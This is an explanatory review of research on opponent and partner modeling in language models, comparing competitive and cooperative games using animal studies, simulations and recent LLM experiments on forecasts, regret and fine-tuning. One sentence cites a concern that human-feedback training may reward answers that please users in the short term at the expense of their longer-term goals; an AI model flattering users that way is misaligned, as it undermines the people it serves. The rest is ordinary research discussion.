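# Do competitive games draw out stronger opponent modeling in language models?

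## What opponent modeling is and why competition might strengthen it

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to predict its behavior from that. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test it in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Many of these tests consist of a short story and a question about what a character believes. In a game, a player must also act on what it infers about the other player, and those inferences affect whether it wins or loses. The other player can be an opponent or a partner, which raises the question of whether language models infer another player's beliefs and intentions better when competing than when cooperating.

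Opponent modeling means forming and updating an estimate of an adversary's beliefs, goals or next action. Partner modeling means doing the same for an agent who shares one's goal. Both can involve beliefs about beliefs. If Ben thinks that Ann believes the key is in the drawer, he holds a first-order belief. If Ben thinks that Ann believes that Ben doesn't know where the key is, his belief is second-order. People readily form such beliefs. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) cites the finding that people who search four boxes for a hidden object tend to skip the box that stands out, because they expect the hider to have expected them to look there.

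Whether the other player is an opponent depends on the payoffs. Suppose two players each choose left or right at the same time. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hide and seek is an example, with the seeker winning by choosing the hider's side:

| | Hider: left | Hider: right |
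|---|---|---|
| **Seeker: left** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Seeker: right** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score. Here two friends who cannot talk to each other want to turn up at the same door:

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both friends still want to meet, but Ann prefers the left door and Ben the right:

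| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In all of these games, a player has to guess the other player's choice to find the best response, the action that earns the most against that expected choice. The hider has a reason to be unpredictable because the hider gains when the seeker guesses wrong, while Ann will try to be obvious because she gains when Ben guesses right. A model may therefore do worse against an opponent than with a partner simply because the opponent is harder to predict.

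### Three readings of the question

The claim that competition strengthens opponent modeling can mean different things. It can be about elicitation, which is getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompt, incentive or setting, without further training. On this reading, a model reasons about a rival's beliefs in a way that it could use for a teammate but does not. The natural test is to keep the model and the game fixed and change only whether the other player is a rival or a teammate.

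The claim that competition strengthens opponent modeling can also mean that training on competitive games builds an ability the model lacked. One example of such training is self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. To check this claim, a researcher would train one copy of a model on competitive games and another on cooperative games, then give both the same unfamiliar test.

The claim may instead be only that competitive games reward opponent modeling more. A model could track opponents and partners equally well and still owe more of its score to that skill in poker than in a cooperative game where a fixed routine is enough. A researcher who looked only at scores could easily mistake this difference in reward for a difference in the model's ability.

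### Where the hypothesis comes from: apes and children

The best-known evidence comes from chimpanzees. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, ran four experiments using cooperative and competitive versions of two tasks, and the chimpanzees did better at both tasks when competing. In one task, object choice, an experimenter hid food in one of two containers and the chimpanzee could open only one. The chimpanzees failed to find the food when a friendly human pointed at the right container, but the same animals found it when a rival human tried and failed to reach that container. The proposed explanation is ecological, since chimpanzees compete over food and rarely tell each other where it is.

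The two arm movements looked alike but call for different inferences. A reach shows what the reacher wants, while a point helps only an animal that understands that someone is trying to inform it. Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, reduced this difference by making both gestures communicative. One experimenter pointed and said "Look here"; another held out a palm and told the ape not to take that one. Twelve apes found the food 69 percent of the time after the prohibition and 56 percent after the helpful point, where chance was 50 percent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .045). Children aged 18 months showed the same pattern as the apes, and children aged 24 months showed the reverse.

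Hare later obtained the opposite result. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos with two visible pieces of banana. A human pointed either at the piece the ape could have (the cooperative condition) or at the piece it could not have (the competitive condition). Apes chose correctly 69 percent of the time in the cooperative condition and 42 percent in the competitive one. Because 42 percent is below chance, it suggests that many apes went wherever the finger pointed. Following the finger also gets the banana in the cooperative condition, so the 69 percent is weak evidence of understanding too.

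Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017), in *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, made a cleaner comparison by changing the payoffs and almost nothing else. They put two apes at an apparatus with a barrier that hid part of it from the second ape. The first ape chose a position, and the second tried to match it. In the cooperative version, both got food if they matched, so the first ape should have chosen a position its partner could see. In the competitive version, the first ape got food only if the second failed to match, so it should have chosen a position behind the barrier. Twelve apes made the right choice 68 percent of the time when cooperating and 44 percent when competing. A separate test found no general preference for visible positions. Four-year-old children did better when competing on an analogous task, with 71 percent correct compared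 with 53 percent when cooperating. Grueneisen and colleagues decline to conclude that apes are better cooperators, because the apes may have understood the cooperative set-up better.

Findings from other ape studies are also mixed. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) report eight experiments that failed to reproduce a key finding from competitive feeding, that chimpanzees choose food a rival cannot see. In *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes*, Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues found that apes failed even when the task was competitive, while five-year-olds passed. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports that result in a cooperative setting, but a published reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, disputes it, citing larger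 samples. Competition does seem to help apes in some tasks, but the 2004 result may reflect their trouble with helpful pointing as much as any general effect of competition, and the best-matched comparison contradicts it.

### What deeper reasoning earns in simulations

In a simulation, the programmer can set how deeply each player reasons and measure the benefit of deeper reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues used simulations to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which is that social cognition evolved because deceiving and manipulating others was advantageous. Their agents played four zero-sum games: rock-paper-scissors, two five-action versions of it, and a bidding game in which each player spends tokens worth 1 to 5 over five rounds.

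Rock-paper-scissors shows how the orders work. Suppose Beth has been playing paper. A zero-order Adam, who reasons only about behavior, expects more paper and plays scissors. A first-order Beth works out what Adam expects and switches to rock. A second-order Adam foresees her switch and plays paper. Across the four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply, and third-order reasoning added little further advantage.

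That result supports the Machiavellian hypothesis only if the same skill is less useful in cooperation. The rival view, the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, holds that people needed theory of mind in order to cooperate. *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, examines this view by simulating a purely cooperative game on a three-by-three grid. A Sender knows where both players' tokens should end up, and can tell the Receiver only by the way he moves his own token. Zero-order agents easily misunderstand each other. If the Receiver responds to a new sequence of moves by going to the wrong tile, the Sender concludes that this sequence sends her to that tile, while she concludes that it means some other tile. A first-order Receiver can do better by inferring that the Sender presumably invented a new signal because none of the established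 ones fits.

First-order and second-order theory of mind helped pairs establish communication faster, but added little once a pair had a working signal. The benefit depended on whether the Sender or the Receiver had the ability, and in some cases agents cooperated better with lower-order theory of mind.

Results were similar in bargaining. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found that first-order agents offered better trades and second-order agents did better still, with diminishing returns beyond second order. Their later paper, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, summarizes the earlier simulations as showing that higher-order reasoning can be useful in competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive settings.

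In the simulations, then, modeling the other player helps in cooperation as well as competition, but the results suggest a difference in timing. Rivals who keep adapting to each other can keep benefiting from modeling, whereas partners benefit mostly until they have settled on a convention. If so, the total score in a long cooperative game will understate how much the players modeled their partners in the first few rounds.

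### The same algorithm as a person or a slot machine

*The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) gives evidence that, in people, a description alone can bring out theory of mind. Participants chose between two options 60 times per session, with 1.3 seconds for each choice. They believed they were playing hide and seek against other people in the room for half of the experiment, and picking between two slot machines for the other half. In both halves they actually faced the same four computer programs. One program chose at random with a 65 percent bias toward one option. A zero-order program tracked the participant's choices, and a first-order program assumed that the participant was tracking *its* choices and predicted accordingly. A second-order program allowed for a participant who reasoned like either the zero-order or the first-order program, and learned which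 kind it faced.

On average, the 26 people in the analysis had 1.79 more wins than losses per 60 rounds against the programs when they thought they were playing people, and 1.28 more losses than wins when they thought they were gambling at a casino. These margins are small. How the game was described made no difference against the biased random program, where reasoning about minds can't help. This counts against the explanation that people simply tried harder when they thought their opponents were human. Statistical models that include recursive reasoning about the opponent also fitted the choices best under the social description, while models without it fitted best under the casino description.

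Fatigue may have lowered the casino scores, because the social games always came first, and participants may have had misleading ideas about how slot machines work. The larger limitation here is that the programs were trying to win in both conditions. The experiment varied whether people thought they were playing with another mind, and a friendly mind might have had the same effect as a hostile one. The results make it plausible that competition draws out stronger opponent modeling, but they don't test that.

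Devaine and colleagues also say they chose hide and seek because in this game, unlike in cooperative games, one can show that expected performance rises with the sophistication of a player's theory of mind. They thus based their design on the claim that competitive games reward theory of mind more than cooperative games do.

### Why language models might differ

This evolutionary history doesn't apply directly to a language model, whose training may well favor cooperation over competition. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which requires guessing what the user wants. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help filing a tax return and may want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation of how filing works. Developers also commonly train models on human feedback, which Street warns may reinforce answers that please users in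 the short term at the expense of their longer-term goals. Training a model to please users would still reward it for guessing correctly what they think. Ordinary assistant training probably gives a model much less practice against someone who benefits from its mistakes, though learning to refuse harmful requests requires some suspicion of the person asking.

Cooperation can also require more modeling than competition. In hide and seek with two hiding places, left and right, a seeker who flips a coin every round breaks even on average whatever the hider does, and so needs no model of the hider. If two friends trying to meet at one of those places each flip a coin, they miss each other half the time. Both places are equally good, so the friends need a shared convention, and to find one each has to consider what the other will find obvious.

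If both friends are copies of one language model, they may share a habit of going left and get a perfect score without modeling each other at all.

### Predicting an opponent and using the prediction

A further distinction affects how to read almost any result on language models in games. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, separate literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent correctly, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing actions that make good use of the prediction. They measure the literal kind by the distance between predicted and actual behavior. For the functional kind they use regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible play against that particular opponent:

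regret over *T* rounds = (*r\**₁ − *r*₁) + (*r\**₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*r\**ₜ − *r*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

Here *r\** is what the best policy would have earned in a round and *r* is what the model earned.

Their simplest case is an opponent who plays rock 100 times in a row. A win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The pattern is obvious after a few rounds, and the best response is to play paper every time, for about 100 points. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly averages zero, and so has a regret of 1 per round. Even mixing is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. It is a sound defense against an opponent who might be clever, but it gives up about 100 points against one who always plays rock.

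Several open models from 2023 did much the same. Against opponents who repeated a single move, they predicted 92 to 97 percent of the moves correctly but still had a regret of between 0.54 and 1.02 per round. An evaluator would have rated their opponent modeling as nearly perfect from the predictions alone, but might have concluded from the points alone that most of them had not noticed the repeated move.

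## Zero-sum games against programmed opponents

Conversely, a model's play can improve while its predictions stay poor. To detect this, a researcher has to know how likely the opponent was to make each move. A human opponent reveals only the moves, but a computer program can calculate a probability for each move before choosing one, and the researcher can compare the model's forecast with those probabilities.

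Two 2026 studies that used programmed opponents in competitive games have findings about OpenAI's models that seem to conflict. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found that GPT-5.4 was less accurate than a constant guess when reporting its opponent's beliefs. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, concluded that GPT-5, an older model, adapted to its opponents better than people did.

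### Hide and seek against programs that model the player

Xie and colleagues had models play 50-round matches of hide and seek. In each round the model and a program choose left or right, and the winner scores +1 and the loser −1. The model sees every earlier round but isn't told what kind of program it is facing.

Three of the programs, ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, are the zero-order, first-order and second-order opponents that Devaine and colleagues used with human participants. ToM0 only tracks the player's choices, while ToM1 and ToM2 also infer how the player learns. They keep track of 2, 13 and 37 numbers, respectively. All three usually take the option with the higher expected payoff, with some randomness. Even people who thought they were playing other people did no better than break even against ToM2.

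The other three programs don't model the player's beliefs. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, another learns which side has won, and the last repeats its choice after a win and changes it after a loss. A player that identifies this last rule can win nearly every round. Google's Gemma 4, with its reasoning mode on, scored 43.9 out of a possible 50 points per match as hider against this program, but lost 1.8 points per match against ToM2. Larger models did not reliably do better against ToM2. As seeker, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0.

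To locate such failures, Xie and colleagues divide each round into a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The forecast is the probability that the opponent will go right. A seeker's best response is to choose the side where the opponent is more likely to be, and a hider's is to choose the other side. A model can go wrong at any step, and its payoff doesn't show which one.

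The recursive programs also estimate the probability that the model will go right. In either role, the model's best response is to do the opposite of the program's prediction. Suppose the estimate is 0.8. If the model is the seeker, the program will probably hide on the left, so the model should go left. If the model is the hider, the program will probably search on the right, so the model should again go left.

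### How a poor forecast can earn a good payoff

Suppose the opponent will go right with probability 0.9 and the model is the seeker. The table shows what follows from three possible forecasts:

| Forecast that the opponent goes right | Squared error | Best response to the forecast | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | right | +0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.1225 | right | +0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.2025 | left | −0.8 |

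With two options, a forecast affects the expected payoff only through which side of 0.5 it is on. The forecasts of 0.95 and 0.55 lead to the same choice and the same expected payoff, although the squared error of 0.55 is 49 times as large. Moving from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the forecast by only 0.1 but turns an expected gain into an expected loss.

A worse forecast can even earn more. If the true probability is 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.16 and leads to the right choice, while a forecast of 0.45 has a squared error of 0.01 and leads to the wrong one. A model may therefore win despite forecasting less accurately than a model that loses.

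### What GPT-5.4 did with its opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six recorded matches and gave GPT-5.4 the history and a number for the opponent program's belief. The model chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7 percent) when the number was its own estimate, and in 52 (96.3 percent) when it was the program's true belief. With the true belief, the forecast error also fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

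The model responded to the value of the belief it was given, not just to the presence of one. With beliefs taken from unrelated matches, the expected payoff was 0.30 points per round lower than with the true beliefs. With the model's own estimates, it was 0.19 points lower. The estimates therefore seem to have been more useful than beliefs from unrelated matches, though the sample is small.

A player could reach 96.3 percent without much reasoning about minds by always doing the opposite of what the opponent expects, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule of this kind could explain the rise. The result does show that GPT-5.4 could turn a correct belief into a good move. It had difficulty with the earlier step of inferring the belief from the history.

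A separate test on 24 recorded matches measured that difficulty directly. GPT-5.4 saw only the history and had to report the opponent's belief. Its average squared error was 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for a constant guess of 0.5. GPT-5.4 was typically off by about 16 percentage points, and the constant guess by about 11.

GPT-5.4's reports may still have been useful. The programs' true beliefs were mostly near 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 was hard to beat on squared error, but that guess gives a player no reason to prefer either side. The reports could have been too extreme yet on the correct side of 0.5 more often than not.

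The histories contained enough information for better forecasts. A predictor that the researchers trained on other matches had a forecast error of 0.019 for the opponent's next move, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, although the predictor had the advantage of training on these particular programs. GPT-5.4 could also do the calculations. When it was given the programs' exact rules, its probability for the next move was almost perfect in 52 of 54 cases. However, asking it to state the opponent's belief before forecasting the move did not reliably improve the forecast.

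### Training that improved play but not beliefs

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each training example paired a game history with the action that would have won the next round. Before training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider.

These payoffs mean the model went from winning about 36 percent of rounds to about half, the same as a coin flip, so the gain could just mean that it became harder to exploit. The improvement also carried over poorly to a different opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the fine-tuned model earned 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

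The researchers trained another version on the same histories to write out the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own move. It too played better against ToM2 in both roles. When asked for the opponent's belief, this version had an average squared error of 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 for a constant guess. The error in its forecasts of the opponent's next move fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but a constant guess had an error of only 0.052. Both tests used just six short histories, so the exact figures are uncertain.

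Part of the improvement in play may have come from the model learning to act on its predictions, not from better predictions. A seeker should go wherever it predicts the opponent will be. In a separate set of games, the untrained model's stated best action as seeker followed from its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Correcting that mistake would raise the payoff even if the predictions didn't improve. It can't explain the hider's gains, though, because the hider's stated best action already followed from its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions.

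A model can also be consistent across these steps and still predict badly. After one run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the model's stated probability, predicted move, best action and final action agreed at least 99 percent of the time. But its forecasts were worse than a constant guess, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

Training directly on the opponent's true move probabilities worked better. When the model received a description of the opponent's type and settings, its forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. On a new set of matches, the error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. Removing the description from half of the training examples narrowed this gap, but forecasts of ToM2 were still not reliably better than a constant guess. The model had learned to forecast opponents described to it, but was much weaker at inferring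 an opponent's type from play alone.

### The inspection game and predicting first

Sohail and colleagues used two games, the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. According to *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, the employee earns a reward only by working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer doesn't. The employee is therefore much like a seeker who wants to match the hider's choice. Sohail and colleagues describe the inspection game as non-cooperative and use the term zero-sum only for rock-paper-scissors.

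Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer. The program tracked how often the employee worked and took into account what the employee expected it to do. The researchers had fitted it to human play. In one condition, they asked some of the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, which other researchers have also tried in coordination games.

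A successful round paid 50 cents, or 50 points for people. An employee who flipped a coin would therefore average 25 per round. The average payoffs per round were:

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
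| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not measured |
| People | about 27 | not tested | not measured |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though it predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin flip would. An employee who always acts on its prediction earns a payoff exactly when the prediction is correct. Gemini's payoff of 22.4 corresponds to success in 45 percent of rounds, which is consistent with predictions slightly worse than chance. Under the ordinary prompt, it succeeded in only 28 percent of rounds.

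A player has to be predictable to do that badly. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5 percent, so the employer could profit by inspecting most of the time. Gemini's low payoff probably has a similar cause. Asking for a prediction made DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 switch between working and shirking far more often, which alone would make them harder to exploit. Only GPT-4.1 then earned clearly more than it would have by flipping a coin, and only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance.

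Xie and colleagues tried a similar prompt in hide and seek, asking the model to write out the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing. Against ToM2, the prompt raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9.0 points per match as hider but had no clear effect as seeker. Against the program that repeats its choice after a win, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about 27 points lower with the prompt as seeker and 32 points lower as hider. So the prompt can help a model a good deal, but it can also disrupt a simple strategy that was already working.

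### Inferring beliefs from choices

Sohail and colleagues wanted to know what reasoning produced these choices. They wrote down several mathematical accounts of how a player might learn, fitted each to the recorded choices, and compared how well each one predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Three of these accounts differ in how they treat the opponent:

- Reinforcement learning repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the opponent.
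- Fictitious play estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
- Influence play also allows for the employer's reaction to the employee's own choices.

The influence-play account updates its estimate after each round as follows:

*p*′ = *p* + η(*e* − *p*) + κ(*w* − *ŵ*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the employer won't inspect, and *p*′ is the new estimate. The value of *e* is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. Similarly, *w* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked, and *ŵ* is the probability of working that the employer seems to have expected. An employee who works when the employer expected shirking can anticipate fewer inspections, so the last term raises the estimate. The weights η and κ set the size of each adjustment, and when κ is zero the account reduces to fictitious play.

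Influence play fit people best. It also fit GPT-5 best without any special prompt, and it fit GPT-4.1 and Gemini best when they had to predict first. Sohail and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent.

Gemini's results are a problem for that reading because, according to the fitted account, it used second-order reasoning in the same condition in which its actual predictions were below chance. A fitted account describes a pattern of choices, and a player can produce that pattern without accurate beliefs. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* treats alternating between working and shirking as a marker of influence play, but a model might alternate for other reasons. The account also only partly reproduced GPT-5's behavior, generating switches in 43 percent of rounds, whereas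 GPT-5 switched in 53 percent.

### GPT-5 at rock-paper-scissors

The rock-paper-scissors results give stronger evidence of adaptation. Each opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and each block lasted 40 rounds. GPT-5 earned more than the human participants against all three levels of opponent. Its average payoff rose by about 0.06 points per round for each additional level of the opponent's reasoning, while people's payoffs fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23.

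Sohail and colleagues then fitted a behavioral model in which the player keeps updating its belief about the opponent's level. GPT-5's choices were consistent with reasoning one level above each opponent, the correct depth. People's choices clearly showed this pattern only against the level-0 program. This part of the analysis excluded the 45 percent of rounds in which the fitted model gave the player no dominant belief. Among the GPT-5 runs in the analysis, those that adapted correctly more often did not earn significantly more.

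The test conditions also favored the models over people. The models saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people saw no such record and had three seconds to choose. GPT-5 clearly won more than people did, but some of its lead may come from having the record and more time to use it.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which compared models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the simpler programs that followed fixed patterns, and they found the patterns sooner. Against the most complex of the fixed-pattern programs, people and all the models won at close to the chance rate.

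Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The programs for people and for the models both tracked the opponent's past moves. A simple count was enough for people, while the best programs for the stronger models tracked how the opponent's next move depended on earlier ones. None of the programs represented what the opponent believed about the player. These programs are only candidate explanations of the choices, and the models may work differently inside. Still, they show that a player can beat people at this game by tracking patterns in more detail, without second-order beliefs.

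GPT-5 may have won in a similar way. A recursive opponent's next move depends on both players' recent moves, so a model that tracks patterns well could learn part of its behavior. But the models studied by Wang and colleagues had limited success against programs that adapted to them, whereas GPT-5 did better against deeper opponents, which is evidence against this explanation. The two studies used different programs, so the comparison is not conclusive.

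### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The main reason is that the two studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for numerical beliefs and compared them with the true values. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its choices, without asking it for predictions. As the example with 0.55 and 0.95 shows, very different forecasts can produce identical choices. GPT-5 could have beaten people with inaccurate forecasts that still usually led it to the right move.

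The opponents' levels don't correspond either. Sohail and colleagues count fictitious play as level 1, but Devaine and colleagues treat it as close to ToM0. The level-2 program in rock-paper-scissors is therefore roughly a ToM1, and ToM2 reasons roughly one step deeper, so Xie and colleagues may simply have given their models a harder opponent. The two studies also differ in the model, the game and the prompts, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would have reported its opponent's beliefs any better than GPT-5.4 did.

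A model might also have a better internal estimate of its opponent than it reports. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts, on the internal activity of three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss). The probes were trained to recover hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card. In four of five tests, they were more accurate than the models' own answers.

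The same study found that the models used this information poorly. Acting optimally on the beliefs that the probes recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. GPT-5.4 might therefore have held a better estimate than it reported, but its improvement with the true beliefs suggests that it wasn't fully using any such estimate. In the matrix games, the closest match to hide and seek, Sobotka and colleagues used opponents with fixed strategies, so a probe that recovers how often an opponent chooses one action may not recover what an adaptive opponent believes.

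If a prompt improves a model's play, that is weak evidence that it improved opponent modeling unless researchers also check the model's predictions. GPT-4.1 comes closest to providing strong evidence. Asking it to predict first raised its payoff, and its predictions were better than chance, but the researchers had no predictions from the ordinary prompt to compare them with.

Neither study has a cooperative condition, so neither can show that competition drew out the opponent modeling it measured. A matched cooperative condition is possible, since Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated the same kind of recursive programs in both hide and seek and a coordination game. The less sophisticated program of a pair mispredicted its opponent in hide and seek but usually predicted its partner well in the coordination game. A fair comparison of language models between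 the two conditions would have to allow for this difference.

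## Repeated two-player games with different incentives

A more direct comparison keeps the format of the game and changes the payoffs. Several studies have done this with two-player games in which each player picks from two or three options. None pairs a zero-sum game with a common-payoff game, so they compare different degrees of conflict rather than full conflict with full cooperation.

### Defecting and taking turns

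In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 1,224 ten-round games against each other. The results appeared in 2025, but the models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, date from 2022 and 2023, so current models may play differently.

Two of the games received most of the attention. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects:

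| | Other: cooperate | Other: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Model: defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

The Battle of the Sexes is the game in which Ann and Ben want to meet but prefer different doors, with football and ballet in place of the doors and larger payoffs:

| | Other: football | Other: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Model: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

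The prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes are both mixed-motive games, but they differ in how much a player gains from predicting the other's next move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more: 10 instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. In the Battle of the Sexes, the better choice depends on what the other player chooses.

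Akata and colleagues scored each model by dividing the points it earned by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favor. GPT-4 scored 87 percent in the prisoner's dilemma family of games and 80 percent in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. The other four models also did better in the prisoner's dilemma family. These scores partly reflect the payoffs. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gets at least half the maximum, whereas a player in the Battle of the Sexes can end up with nothing.

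Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. It may still have understood the program. When told in advance what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started to cooperate again.

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, so it matched the program in only half the rounds. It averaged 5 points per round this way, whereas alternating with the program would have earned it 8.5.

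Yet when asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 got the alternation right from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when it was only observing the game. It had the literal theory of mind it needed but did not use it to choose its own moves. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 5, and the share of matching rounds rose from 50 to 80 percent.

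The same prompt helped in games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prompt. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt made GPT-4 and its human partner choose the same option more often and raised the partner's score. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made both players cooperate slightly more often but left people's scores about the same.

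GPT-4 therefore did well in games where one option is better whatever the other player does, and badly in games where it had to adjust to the other player. On this evidence, its stronger results in the prisoner's dilemma may not come from better opponent modeling at all.

### Prediction and regret across games

Riemer and colleagues used the same two games with the same payoffs and added rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum. Their results on prediction accuracy and regret therefore cover games with different incentives. In the simplest version, the other player repeats one option for 100 rounds.

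The regrets in the two games aren't directly comparable, because a round of rock-paper-scissors is worth at most 1 point and a round of the Battle of the Sexes up to 10. One way to rescale them is to divide each regret by that of a player who chooses at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player's regret is 1 point per round. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply earns 10 or 7 points, or 8.5 on average if the partner is equally likely to repeat either option. A random player earns half of that, so its regret is 4.25 points per round.

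| Model | Correct predictions: rock-paper-scissors | Correct predictions: Battle of the Sexes | Regret relative to random play: rock-paper-scissors | Regret relative to random play: Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 97% | 54% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 85% | 44% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91% | 94% | 18% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32B) | 64% | 97% | 7% | 3% |

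The last model is a smaller one that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Prompts differed between models, so the useful comparison is within each row. Random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time in rock-paper-scissors and 50 percent in the Battle of the Sexes, which accounts for some of the difference in accuracy between the games.

Only Mistral Large 2 did clearly better in the competitive game, and whether a model shows such a difference depends on the prompt. When Riemer and colleagues asked Llama 3 to reason step by step instead of answering directly, its relative regret fell from 44 to 21 percent in rock-paper-scissors but rose from 33 to 58 percent in the Battle of the Sexes. Llama 3 therefore did much better in the competitive game only when it was given the step-by-step prompt.

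The published regrets for the prisoner's dilemma are harder to use. One partner in that game plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 reportedly had a regret of 4.79 points per round against this partner, but with the payoffs given, even the worst possible play earns only about 3 points per round less than the best.

Some failures were not caused by poor prediction. When the prompt told Llama 3 what the other player was about to do, the model still had 24 percent of a random player's regret in rock-paper-scissors and 32 percent in the Battle of the Sexes. A simple learning program that started without the payoff table had 8 and 5 percent, respectively.

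Asking for a prediction first had worked for GPT-4, but the results were different for Mixtral, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2. The prompt reduced their regret in rock-paper-scissors but made little difference in the Battle of the Sexes. Sohail and colleagues also found that it raised payoffs in the inspection game. The prompt seems to help different models in different games, so it can't be a general fix for poor coordination.

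The distilled DeepSeek-R1 played better than it predicted, the opposite of GPT-4. When a rock-paper-scissors opponent kept repeating the same move, it predicted that move only 64 percent of the time but nearly always played the winning reply. An evaluator judging it by its stated predictions would have underrated its play.

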